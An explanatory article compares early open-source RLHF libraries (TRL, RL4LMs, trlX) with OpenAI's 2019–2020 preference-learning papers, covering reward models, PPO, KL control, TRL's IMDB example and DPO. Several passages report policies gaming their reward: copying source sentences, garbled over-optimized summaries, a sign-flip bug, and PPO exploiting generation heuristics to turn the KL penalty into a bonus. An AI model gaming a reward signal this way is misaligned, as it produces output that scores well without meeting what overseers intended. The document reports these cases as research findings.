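# Early open-source RLHF libraries and how closely they reproduced OpenAI's preference-learning results

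## What OpenAI published in 2019 and 2020, and the method the libraries copied

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. People compare texts the model has generated, and a second model learns to score texts by predicting which ones people prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the first model so that its texts score higher. Researchers had earlier tried the method in simulated environments such as Atari games and robotics tasks, and two OpenAI papers applied it to large pretrained language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize articles and Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained only on summaries of Reddit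 posts. They used larger models and supervised the people making the comparisons much more closely.

OpenAI released neither project in a form that outsiders could rerun at full size, but between 2020 and 2023 three open-source libraries offered working code. Leandro von Werra and colleagues built the first, TRL (Transformer Reinforcement Learning), on Hugging Face's model library and date it to 2020. In *TRL* (2020), they write that their reinforcement learning code "largely follows the structure" of OpenAI's 2019 paper. The library's showcase, documented in Weights & Biases' *An Example of Transformer Reinforcement Learning*, trained GPT-2 to finish film reviews on a positive note. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, Fraunhofer IAIS and the University of Washington released RL4LMs in October 2022. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy and colleagues,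 2022) presented the library along with a benchmark and a new algorithm, and attributed slow progress in the field partly to the lack of open implementations.

The research group CarperAI wrote the third library, trlX, for distributed training of larger models. On the project's code page, *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X*, CarperAI thanks von Werra for TRL, which "initially inspired this repo". The developers had a Reddit summarization example online by January 2023. They described it in Weights & Biases' *Implementing RLHF*, which opens with the two OpenAI papers. The library's own paper, *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023), followed at a conference that December.

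### The method

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a rule for choosing the next step a policy, written π. Training starts from an existing model, and a frozen copy of that model, written ρ, serves as the reference. Stiennon and colleagues first fine-tuned their starting model on human-written summaries, producing a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a collection of books, for the story continuations, but their main summarizers started from GPT-2 without any training on human summaries.

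Human labelers then made comparisons, picking the best of four continuations of a prompt in 2019 and the better of two summaries in 2020. The 2019 team had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10 but dropped them because good labelers used the scale differently from one another and their scores drifted as the policy changed.

The reward model learns from these choices. It is a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and a text y. If the labeler picked text b out of four, the 2019 loss, the quantity that training minimizes, is

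loss = −E[ log( exp r(x, y_b) / Σ_i exp r(x, y_i) ) ]

The fraction is the probability that the reward model assigns to the labeler's actual choice, so the loss falls as the chosen text's score rises above the others. With only two texts the formula reduces to the version of 2020,

loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) ) ]

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A lead of 0.5 in score then corresponds to a predicted 62 percent chance that a labeler prefers the text, and a lead of 2 to 88 percent. (The 2019 paper prints its loss without the minus sign, as does the conference version of *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Anyone who minimized the printed formula would train the reward model to give the chosen text the lower score.)

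The reward model's loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and each team chose its own. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over texts from the starting model. The 2020 team shifted the scores so that the human reference summaries averaged 0.

A policy that chased this score alone would soon find odd texts that the reward model overrates. Both papers therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

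R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability of the whole text under the policy, and ρ(y|x) is its probability under the reference model. The average of log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over texts the policy generates is the KL divergence between the two models, measured in nats. A divergence of 6 nats on a 24-token continuation means that, in geometric average, each token is about 1.28 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, and the whole text about 400 times as probable. The coefficient β sets how much the reward is reduced for each nat of divergence.

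For a given β the best possible policy has a known form, which Ziegler and colleagues give:

π_opt(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) exp( r(x, y) / β )

The ideal policy is thus the reference model with its probabilities reweighted by the reward. At β = 0.05, the value in the main 2020 runs, a summary that scores 0.1 higher than another equally probable under the reference model would become e², or about 7.4, times as probable. A small β makes the policy very sensitive to small differences in score, including those caused by the reward model's errors.

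The 2019 team used the penalty for several purposes. It keeps the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In the story tasks it was also part of the task definition, because labelers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. A bug illustrated this last role. A coding change flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the text was fluent and as bad as possible by the labelers' standards. The labelers had been told to mark down sexually explicit continuations, so the model, which was training while the researchers slept, learned to write only those.

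Maximizing R is the job of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017. The policy generates a batch of episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one sampled continuation that the reward model scores once. PPO then works out for every token t an advantage A(t), an estimate of how much better things went after that token than one could have expected. Sifa and colleagues write out the quantity that PPO maximizes, averaged over tokens:

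min( q(t) A(t), clip( q(t), 1 − ε, 1 + ε ) A(t) )

The ratio q(t) is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy generated the batch. If the token's advantage is positive, raising its probability improves the objective only until q(t) reaches 1 + ε; if the advantage is negative, lowering its probability improves the objective only until q(t) reaches 1 − ε. This clipping keeps any one batch from changing the policy too much, which allows several passes over the same samples. OpenAI made four passes per batch in both papers.

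To estimate the advantage PPO needs an expectation to compare against, and the value function V supplies it: a network that predicts, at each token, the reward still to come. The reward model scores only finished texts, so r arrives at the last token. The KL penalty, by contrast, splits into one term per token, because the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Writing R(t) for the reward at token t, generalized advantage estimation combines these pieces as

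δ(t) = R(t) + γ V(t+1) − V(t)

A(t) = δ(t) + γλ δ(t+1) + (γλ)² δ(t+2) + …

Each δ is the value function's prediction error at one step. The discount γ was 1 in both papers, so a later reward counted as much as an early one. Lowering the second parameter, λ, reduces noise but makes the advantage depend more on the value function. At λ = 1 the sum uses all the rewards that followed, while at λ = 0 it uses only the next reward and V's estimate of the rest. The 2020 runs used λ = 0.95. In a 48-token summary, the final score then enters the first token's advantage with a weight of only 0.95^47, about 9 percent, and the remaining credit comes through the value function's predictions. A poor value function therefore hurts training. The policy and value function shared a network in 2019, but in 2020 OpenAI gave the value function its own, initialized from the reward model.

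The last component deals with β. Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they replaced the constant with an adaptive KL controller that steers toward a chosen target:

e(t) = clip( (KL(t) − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β(t+1) = β(t) × (1 + K_β e(t)), with K_β = 0.1

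In these two lines, t counts updates, not tokens. Suppose the target is 10 nats and the policy has drifted to 15. The relative error is 0.5, the clip cuts it to 0.2, and β rises by 2 percent, the largest step the rule allows. About 35 such steps in a row would double β. OpenAI used the controller for the story tasks, with targets of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive writing. It trained its summarizers with a fixed β of 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts in 2019, and 0.05 in the main runs of 2020. TRL and RL4LMs adopted the adaptive version.

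### 2019: story continuations and summaries that copied

The main 2019 experiments used the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. In the story tasks, the policy received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus and added 24 more. Training lasted 2 million episodes, split into about 2,000 batches of 1,024.

Ziegler and colleagues first tested their method without human labelers, on a mock sentiment task where they knew the reward exactly. They trained a classifier on Amazon product reviews and used its log odds that a text was a positive review as the true reward. They then trained a 124-million-parameter policy in two ways. In the first, PPO used the classifier's score directly. In the second, a simulated labeler always picked the continuation that the classifier rated highest, and PPO used only a reward model trained on those picks. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated comparisons, the second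 way did nearly as well as the first. Because the true reward was known, the team could also estimate the best score attainable at each KL divergence. After 2 million episodes PPO was still well below that score, though longer training closed most of the gap.

The direct-access arm of this test is the closest OpenAI precedent for the libraries' film-review examples. It uses a sentiment classifier as the reward, a small GPT-2 as the policy, and no human labels in the loop. It tests whether the optimizer works. The 2019 paper has separate evidence on whether people like the results.

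For the human-judged versions, labelers hired through the company Scale AI picked the most "positive and happy" or the most "vividly descriptive" of four continuations. To give them something like whole sentences, the team cut each continuation at a period between tokens 16 and 24, and during training gave any continuation without such a period a fixed reward of −1. With a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons, the policy beat untuned GPT-2 on 88 percent of 1,024 held-out excerpts for sentiment and 86 percent for descriptiveness. A majority of three labelers decided each comparison. The paper's introduction gives 86 percent for sentiment, but its table and OpenAI's accompanying blog post, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), both give 88, so the introduction probably repeats the descriptiveness figure by mistake. Neither quadrupling the labels to 20,000 nor collecting them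 during training instead of beforehand made a clear difference.

Labelers also chose this sentiment policy, which was trained on human comparisons, over one trained on the Amazon classifier 77 percent of the time. A high score from a sentiment classifier is therefore weak evidence that people will prefer a text, even for a task as simple as writing cheerful prose.

Summarization went less well. The policy received up to 500 tokens of a CNN/Daily Mail news article or a Reddit post, followed by "TL;DR:", and generated up to 75 tokens. Reddit users write "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") before a short summary of their own post, so the posts come with a human reference summary. The main models used 60,000 comparisons collected online, meaning that as training ran, labelers judged samples from the current policy and the team retrained the reward model, 19 times in all.

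This and all later work on the task uses ROUGE and win rates. ROUGE measures the overlap between a generated summary and a human reference, in single words (ROUGE-1), word pairs (ROUGE-2) or the longest common subsequence (ROUGE-L). A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one system's output to a named alternative. The table gives both measures for the Reddit posts. It also gives the share of summary sentences that do not occur in the Reddit post, taken from OpenAI's blog post, and the results of the team's own accuracy check of 30 summaries.

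| Source of the summary | Average ROUGE | Win rate of the 60,000-comparison policy against it | Sentences not found in the post | Accurate summaries out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untuned | 10.6 | 96% | 96.3% | 6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11.9 | 97% | 96.9% | 8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RLHF | 12.5 | 80% | 94.0% | 11 |
| RLHF with 60,000 comparisons | 11.2 | – | 29.0% | 26 |
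| First three sentences of the post | 11.8 | 45% | – | – |
| Human reference summary | – | 96% | 98.9% | – |

The policy's summaries beat the human references 96 percent of the time but lost to the first three sentences of the post. The policy had learned to copy rather than summarize. On Reddit posts, 71 percent of its sentences came whole from the source, and on news, 98 percent did. It did choose what to copy, skipping greetings such as "hi" at the start of a post, but untuned GPT-2 skipped them too. Copying kept the summaries truthful, while the supervised models' summaries often were not. The researchers themselves thought the human references were better, and their explanation for the copying was that hurried labelers had used it as a quick test of accuracy.

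The numbers are also noisy. The Reddit policy trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40 percent of the time, and the team had no estimate of the variation between training runs. Two researchers agreed on the best of four Reddit summaries about 61 percent of the time, while a researcher and a hired labeler agreed 38 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality was limiting the method and that online collection had made it worse, since they often noticed that labeling standards had slipped only after a run had finished. They planned to switch to collecting labels in large batches.

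### 2020: Reddit summaries preferred to the human ones

Stiennon and colleagues carried out that plan by sending labelers a batch of comparisons, retraining the reward model on everything collected so far, training new policies, and sampling from those for the next batch. According to OpenAI's blog post on the project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors, paid them by the hour, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labelers now agreed with researchers on 77 percent of a set of two-way comparisons, and researchers agreed with each other on 73 percent. Chance agreement on two-way comparisons is 50 percent, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 2019 figures for four-way comparisons.

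The data came from a collection of about 3 million Reddit posts. The team filtered these for quality and kept only posts whose own summary was between 24 and 48 tokens long, which left 123,169 posts for supervised training and evaluation. PPO needs no reference summaries, so the team could use 287,790 posts for that step. More than half of the filtered training set came from one forum about relationships.

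The policies were GPT-3-style models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, each trained for 1 million episodes against a reward model of its own size. Labelers compared the models' summaries with those the Reddit users had written. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF policy's summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times as large. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy's win rate was about 70 percent, which fell to about 65 when the team corrected for length. The policies had learned to write close to the length limit, and labelers liked longer summaries. On a seven-point scale for overall quality, labelers gave the larger policy the top score 45 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the supervised model of the same size and 23 percent for the human references.

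The copying problem did not return. At 6.7 billion parameters, the overlap in word pairs between summary and post was 46 percent for the RLHF policy and 49 percent for the supervised model. Several things had changed at once, including the supervised start, the labeling, the model size and the filtered data, and the paper does not separate their effects on copying.

The policies also summarized news articles acceptably without further training. On CNN/Daily Mail, labelers rated the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF policy 5.25 out of 7. Its supervised counterpart, also trained only on Reddit, scored 4.41. The human references scored 5.54, and copying the first three sentences of each article scored 6.23. Length affects this comparison too, since the Reddit-trained policies wrote summaries little more than half as long as the references.

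To evaluate the reward model, the team measured how often it gave the higher score to the summary a labeler had preferred. They compared this rate with how often a second labeler chose the same summary and how often ROUGE scored that summary higher.

| Summaries under comparison | Reward model, 1.3B | Reward model, 6.7B | Second labeler | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3B supervised model | 65.8% | 70.8% | 68.6% | 57.7% |
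| Reddit, 6.7B supervised model | 67.5% | 69.7% | 70.8% | 56.9% |
| Reddit, 6.7B RLHF policy | 57.4% | 62.3% | 60.4% | 49.9% |
| News, 6.7B supervised model | 64.8% | 66.5% | 66.9% | 55.2% |

The larger reward model agreed with a labeler about as often as another labeler did. (For the smaller model on news, the paper's text gives 62.4 percent instead of 64.8. In the underlying table, 62.4 is the figure for summary length as a predictor, so the number in the text seems to come from the wrong column.) Accuracy rose by about 1.1 percentage points with each doubling of the data and 1.8 with each doubling of model size. Labelers disagreed with each other on three comparisons in ten, so the models' agreement rates could not have been much higher, though they are low compared with the accuracy of an ordinary classifier.

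A quick check using ROUGE alone can't show whether a reproduction's summaries are as good as OpenAI's. When labelers compared two summaries from the RLHF policy, ROUGE predicted their choice no better than chance. With the near-deterministic sampling that worked best for every model, the RLHF policies scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the supervised models, even though people preferred the RLHF summaries.

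The reward model also became unreliable when policies were optimized too strongly against it. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an earlier reward model with progressively weaker KL penalties. Lowering β from 0.10 to 0.05 let the divergence grow from 3.8 to 19 nats. As the penalty weakened, labelers' ratings of the summaries first rose and then fell, while the predicted score kept climbing. With the weakest penalties, higher predicted scores went with worse summaries. The blog post shows an example, a garbled summary of a man's question about taking up gymnastics that opens "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The final policies used β = 0.05 and had divergences of 18 nats for the smaller model and 14 for the larger.

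### What OpenAI released

OpenAI released a code repository, *lm-human-preferences*, with the 2019 paper. It contained code for training a reward model from existing labels and running PPO against it, along with many of the human labels and some trained models. OpenAI had tested the code only on the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and the published models were that size. The labels came from runs with the 774-million-parameter model, so an outsider who used them was training a small model on judgments of a larger model's writing. OpenAI did not release the system for collecting labels during training, which the 2019 summarizers had depended on.

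The 2019 code had also become hard to run. When Hugging Face engineers tried to rerun it for *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), they found part of the data corrupted or lost and substituted similar datasets. The code was written for an old version of TensorFlow and ran on only one configuration, a machine with eight 32 GB Nvidia V100 GPUs. The engineers got it running, and their own rewrite produced learning curves nearly identical to the original's on the two story tasks. The rewrite, which came three years after TRL first appeared, showed that people prepared to match the 2019 method detail by detail could reproduce it at 124 million parameters.

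OpenAI's 2020 release favored data over code, the reverse of its 2019 release. The repository for *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) held 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, the ratings from the evaluations and the filtered Reddit posts. Users could also run the trained 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline, reward model and RLHF policy. OpenAI did not release the training code or the 6.7-billion-parameter models. Training the larger policy with PPO had taken about 320 GPU-days, more than most academic groups could have managed even with the code.

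Outsiders who wanted a Reddit summarizer could therefore train a reward model on the comparisons OpenAI had used and check their summaries against those of an OpenAI policy. But they had to write the PPO stage for a model of that size themselves, guided by the paper's appendix and the older code for a model a tenth as large. The trlX and TRL developers both attempted it. The first open reproduction of how the 2020 results improve with model size came only in March 2024, with *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Its policies of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter checkpoint.

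## TRL: training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews

TRL's main example is a notebook in which Leandro von Werra trained GPT-2 to write favorable continuations of film reviews from their opening words. The openings come from a public dataset of 50,000 IMDB reviews labeled positive or negative. An early project page, GitHub's *Welcome to Transformer Reinforcement Learning (trl)*, lists GPT-2 as the only supported model and describes a trainer that needs just a query, a response and a reward for each episode. The reward can come from a person or another model. The notebook uses a sentiment classifier, so anyone with a suitable GPU could run the example without collecting labels.

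### The example as code

The policy is GPT-2 small, which von Werra had fine-tuned on IMDB reviews for one epoch (one pass through the data), so it already wrote in the style of film reviews before PPO began. The code in Hugging Face's *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews* loads this model twice, once as the policy and once as the frozen reference. An extra output layer on the policy predicts a value at each token, so the policy and value function share a network, as in OpenAI's 2019 work.

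The classifier is DistilBERT, a compact version of the BERT language model, also fine-tuned on IMDB. It outputs a logit (an unnormalized score) for each sentiment, and the notebook uses the positive logit as the reward. "This movie was really good!!" scores 2.56, and the same sentence with "bad" instead of "good" scores −2.73. OpenAI's mock sentiment task instead used the log odds, which for this kind of classifier are the positive logit minus the negative one. In both test sentences the two logits are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, so the log odds (4.85 and −5.06) are about twice TRL's reward. A KL coefficient of 0.2 on TRL's reward is therefore about as strict as 0.4 would be on the same classifier's log odds.

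The prompts come from the dataset's training half. The code keeps every review longer than 200 characters, which leaves 24,895 of 25,000, although the notebook's text gives the minimum as 500. It then cuts each review to its first 2 to 7 tokens, so a prompt can be as short as "This movie". Continuations are 4 to 15 tokens long. The configuration gives these ranges as 2 to 8 and 4 to 16, but Python's range function excludes its upper limit.

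For each batch of 256 prompts, the policy samples one continuation per prompt, the classifier scores prompt and continuation together, and the trainer runs one PPO step. The trainer applies the KL penalty at each token and adds the classifier's score at the last token. If a continuation scores 2.5 and its log-probability is 3 nats higher under the policy than under the reference, a KL coefficient of 0.2 gives a total reward of 2.5 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.9. This penalty is light, since it would take 15 nats of divergence to offset a rise in score from −0.5 to 2.5.

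The notebook samples from the model's full distribution and switches off the text-generation heuristics in Hugging Face's model library. The KL penalty depends on this, because the average of log(π/ρ) estimates the divergence only if the texts are sampled from π. If the library blocks the end-of-text token until the text reaches a minimum length, the policy can move probability onto that token without generating it. The tokens it does generate then become less probable than under the reference, so log(π/ρ) turns negative and the penalty becomes a bonus. According to Weights & Biases, PPO exploited the library's heuristics during development, and plots of the log-probabilities helped to investigate the problem. Hugging Face later made the trainer warn users to check their generation settings when the average divergence estimate falls below −1.

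### Settings and their origin

According to the notebook, its parameters are "mostly taken from the original paper", meaning the 2019 paper. The table compares them with the values in that paper and in OpenAI's released code, which *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* documents.

| Setting | TRL example | OpenAI, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.41 × 10⁻⁵ for the style tasks |
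| PPO passes per batch | 4 | 4 |
| Discount γ | 1 | 1 |
| λ in advantage estimation | 0.95 | Not given in the paper |
| Clip range for the policy | 0.2 | Not given in the paper |
| Clip range for the value function | 0.2 | Not given in the paper |
| Weight of the value loss | 0.1 | Not given in the paper |
| Initial KL coefficient β | 0.2 | 0.15 in the released code |
| KL target | 6 nats | 6, 8 or 10 nats, depending on the task |
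| Controller horizon | 10,000 | 10,000 in the released code |
| Batch size | 256 | 1,024 for the style tasks |
| Episodes | 20,000 | 2 million |

The learning rate, the number of passes and γ match the paper exactly. For the four values missing from the paper, Ziegler and colleagues refer readers to the defaults of an existing PPO implementation. (The value clip limits how far a value prediction can move in one step, and the value weight sets how much the value function's errors count in the total loss.) The horizon appears only in OpenAI's code. The KL target of 6 nats also matches the code, which used it for both sentiment and descriptiveness, whereas the paper's human-judged sentiment runs used 10. The forward batch size of 16 only splits the computation to save memory.

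Von Werra reduced the batch size to a quarter of OpenAI's and the number of episodes to a hundredth. Episodes are labelled "steps" in the configuration, but the code divides their number by the batch size and rounds up to 79 batches. Training therefore runs for 20,224 episodes, which is less than one pass through the reviews.

Hugging Face's *Trainer* lists these values for the initial coefficient, target, horizon, batch size and episode count as the defaults for all PPO training in the library. Users who changed only the model and the reward therefore kept the KL target and episode count from a demonstration with continuations of at most 15 tokens.

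The same documentation gives a default mini-batch of one text, so PPO updates the weights after every sample. A run of 79 batches, with four passes over each, would then make about 81,000 updates. OpenAI used the whole batch for each update and made about 7,800 in a full run. At these defaults, TRL makes ten times as many updates from a hundredth of the data, and each update is far noisier.

### The result

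Training took about two hours on one V100 GPU. At the end, the notebook draws 16 prompts at random and generates two continuations of each, one from the reference model and one from the trained policy.

| Reward on 16 prompts | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Median | −0.55 | 2.48 |

After training, the median continuation scored almost as high as "this movie was really good!!". If the two logits are again equal in size and opposite in sign, the classifier's probability that the median text is positive rose from about 25 percent to 99 percent. The mean after training is lower than the median because a minority of continuations still scored poorly.

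Sixteen prompts are enough to show the direction of the change in mean reward but not to measure its size. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of about 2, which is plausible for scores that mostly fall between −3 and 3, each mean has a standard error of 0.5, and the rise of 1.53 is only about two standard errors of the difference. The training log is better evidence that the policy improved, since it records 256 rewards per batch. The log, kept in Weights & Biases, shows a broad spread of mediocre scores in the first ten batches and a solid band of high scores later.

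The evaluation prompts also came from the reviews the policy trained on, about four in five of which had already served as PPO prompts. Such short openings leave little to memorize, so this reuse probably inflates the result less than the small sample distorts it. The notebook reports a single run, with no measure of fluency or human judgment. The same classifier supplied both the reward and the final scores, so the figures measure how well PPO raised that classifier's output, not whether a reader would find the reviews more positive or well written.

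### How far the KL coefficient could move

According to the notebook, the divergence has probably not reached its target by the end of the training curves, and reaching it would take longer training or a higher initial coefficient. A higher coefficient pushes the policy back toward the reference, so this advice makes sense only if the divergence was above the target of 6 nats. In that case, the penalty was too weak and the controller had not strengthened it enough.

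The 2019 paper's controller has a fixed gain of 0.1, which lets β change by at most 2 percent per batch. Hugging Face's TRL code replaces the fixed gain with the number of episodes divided by the horizon. The trainer calls the controller once per step and passes in the batch size as the number of episodes. With 256 episodes and a horizon of 10,000, the gain is 0.0256, so β can change by at most 0.2 × 0.0256, or about 0.5 percent, per step.

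Over 79 batches, the limits are

0.2 × (1 − 0.00512)^79 ≈ 0.13

0.2 × (1 + 0.00512)^79 ≈ 0.30

In practice, β has even less room to move than these limits suggest. The policy starts out identical to the reference, so the first divergence is zero and the controller begins by lowering β. It can raise β only after the divergence has passed 6 nats. Doubling β would take at least 136 batches, and the whole run has 79. With a fixed gain of 0.1, which RL4LMs hard-codes for every batch size, the same 79 batches could have taken β anywhere from 0.04 to 0.96.

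TRL uses the same rule as OpenAI's released code, which also divides by the horizon. With OpenAI's batches of 1,024 episodes, the gain is 0.1024, which the paper rounds to 0.1. Four TRL batches contain as many episodes as one OpenAI batch and can move β by about as much. The difference is in the length of training. A controller with this horizon takes tens of thousands of episodes to make a large correction, and TRL's example stops at 20,000, so in practice the "adaptive" coefficient was close to constant.

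A target of 6 nats was also looser here than in OpenAI's style tasks, because TRL's continuations are shorter. The target allows 0.25 nats per token over OpenAI's 24 tokens, but 0.63 over TRL's average of 9.5. Each token in TRL can therefore be, on average, 1.9 times as probable under the policy as under the reference, compared with 1.3 times for OpenAI.

The task needs much less divergence than that. About half of the reference model's continuations in the 16-prompt sample had negative scores. A policy that kept only the better half, in their original proportions, would diverge from the reference by log 2, or 0.7 nats. At 6 nats, a policy could produce only the best 1 in 400. If the trained model really was above 6 nats and still produced some negative reviews, it earned less reward than that divergence allows. This would agree with the 2019 finding that PPO remained well below the best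 attainable reward for its divergence, even after a hundred times as many episodes.

### Comparison with OpenAI's mock sentiment task

In one version of OpenAI's mock sentiment task, PPO trained the model directly on a classifier's score. TRL's example has the same structure and uses a GPT-2 of the same size, but almost every other choice differs.

| | OpenAI's mock sentiment task | TRL's IMDB example |
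|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning before PPO | BookCorpus | IMDB reviews |
| Prompt | 32–64 tokens from a book | 2–7 tokens from a film review |
| Continuation | 24 tokens | 4–15 tokens |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | 1 |
| Classifier | Six-layer transformer trained on Amazon reviews | DistilBERT trained on IMDB reviews |
| Reward | Log odds of a positive review | Logit of the positive class |
| KL target | 8 nats | 6 nats |
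| Training | 2 million episodes, about 2,000 batches | 20,224 episodes, 79 batches |
| Random seeds | 5 | 1 |

The change of corpus makes TRL's task easier in one respect. OpenAI trained its classifier on product reviews and then used it to score fiction, whereas TRL's prompts, policy and classifier all draw on the same film reviews, where opinions are expected and the vocabulary matches the classifier's training data. But TRL's classifier was trained on complete reviews, nearly all longer than 200 characters, and in the example it scores fragments of 6 to 22 tokens that often break off mid-sentence.

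The lengths also change how much the policy affects the score. On average, it writes about two thirds of the text that TRL's classifier scores, compared with one third in OpenAI's task, where the excerpt's sentiment counts for more. The two setups also differ in temperature, which divides the logits before sampling. Ziegler and colleagues used temperatures below 1, which favor likely tokens, in all their experiments to get better samples. TRL samples at 1, so its policy picks unlikely tokens more often.

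TRL's example also omits the arm of the mock task in which PPO used a reward model learned from simulated choices. The notebook has no comparisons and no learned reward model, so it tests PPO and the KL penalty but not the step from human choices to a reward. The example is analogous to OpenAI's experiment, but Von Werra did not present it as a replication, and the two sets of scores can't be compared directly because they have no common scale. The example does show that an independent implementation of the optimizer could raise a classifier's score on a small task.

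### Criticism of the default models

The best-known criticism of the example's models comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way of training on preferences without PPO. The method, DPO, starts from the formula for the ideal policy, π_opt ∝ ρ exp(r/β). Solving it for the reward gives β log(π/ρ) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two texts answer the same prompt, so the reward model's loss becomes a loss on the policy itself:

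loss = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_chosen|x) / ρ(y_chosen|x) ) − β log( π(y_rejected|x) / ρ(y_rejected|x) ) ) ]

"Direct Preference Optimization" tested DPO on IMDB prompts of 2 to 8 tokens. It used GPT-2 large and a classifier based on RoBERTa-large, a bigger relative of BERT, because "the default ones" reportedly wrote low-quality text and gave somewhat inaccurate rewards. The paper gives no measurements to support this.

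The sentence doesn't name the library whose defaults it refers to. TRL is the most likely candidate, since the prompt lengths match the limits in von Werra's configuration and the same appendix describes a "TRL" run with that library's hyperparameters. But the main text cites a release of trlX, which lists von Werra as the first contributor, for its off-the-shelf PPO. The complaint about text quality applies to von Werra's model in either case, because a trlX configuration in Weights & Biases' *Hyperparameter Optimization Report* (2022) starts its sentiment example from the same fine-tuned GPT-2.

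The criticism matters more for the DPO experiment than for tests of whether PPO can raise a given score, which are valid even if the score is a poor measure of sentiment. The DPO experiment used the classifier's scores as ground truth to label the preference pairs (six for each of 25,000 prompts) and then to evaluate the methods, so errors in the classifier would have affected both the training data and the results.

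*Direct Preference Optimization* plots reward against KL divergence over 22 training runs, a fuller test than the notebook's before-and-after means. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's true scores. The experiments included both the off-the-shelf PPO and a custom version with normalized rewards, further tuning and batches of 1,024. If the horizon stayed at 10,000, the larger batch also restored OpenAI's 2 percent limit on changes to β.

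### Later uses of the IMDB task

Other TRL examples were based on this one. Hugging Face's *Sentiment Examples* lists a notebook that trains GPT-2 to write with a requested sentiment, a script for several GPUs, and a version for T5, a model with a separate encoder for its input. The PPO guide in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* used von Werra's classifier as its sample reward model. After a rewrite of the PPO code, the quick test in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* switched to descriptiveness data and a dummy reward model, but Hugging Face's *Sentiment Tuning Examples* still listed the original notebook.

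Researchers have mostly followed the DPO design, in which a classifier provides a known reward for comparing training methods. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) used it to compare DPO with LRML, a newly discovered loss function. For β between 0.025 and 0.1, LRML achieved higher rewards than DPO with less divergence from the reference model. At β values of 0.5 and 1.0, both methods diverged more and achieved lower rewards, even though the stronger penalty should have kept the policies closer to the reference. LRML's rewards were still generally higher than DPO's.

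*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) used the RoBERTa classifier from the DPO experiment to calculate the exact probability that one continuation is preferred to another. Human choices are only samples from such probabilities, so the artificial task allows a more direct check of a preference model's estimates.

The original DistilBERT classifier also remains in use. *PITA* (2025), which steers a model during generation, used the classifier's positive logit as the reward and tested on 5,000 prompts. A method with access to the true reward did best, and PITA did best among those that used only preferences. PITA's prompts were 60 tokens long, and Ramamurthy and colleagues had used prompts of up to 64 tokens for RL4LMs. When that much of the review is already written, the reviewer's opinion strongly influences the score, so these results are not comparable with those from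 von Werra's prompts of 2 to 7 tokens, even where the classifier is the same.

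## RL4LMs: film reviews as one task in a benchmark

RL4LMs uses the film-review task as one of seven text-generation problems for comparing training methods. In the RL4LMs paper, Ramamurthy and colleagues ran each IMDB setting with five random seeds, varied the KL target and the discount separately, and paid people to rate the output. Their results are therefore better evidence of how PPO behaves on the task than TRL's notebook, which reports a single run. However, almost all their rewards are automatic scores, and they trained on human choices, as OpenAI did, in only one small experiment.

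### Text generation as a series of decisions

The developers combined Hugging Face's model library with stable-baselines3, a general collection of reinforcement learning algorithms. They adapted PPO and two older algorithms, A2C and TRPO, to language models and added one of their own, NLPO. These algorithms are designed for a Markov decision process, in which an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. In RL4LMs, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is choosing the next token, which is added to the text. The episode ends at an end-of-text token or a length limit.

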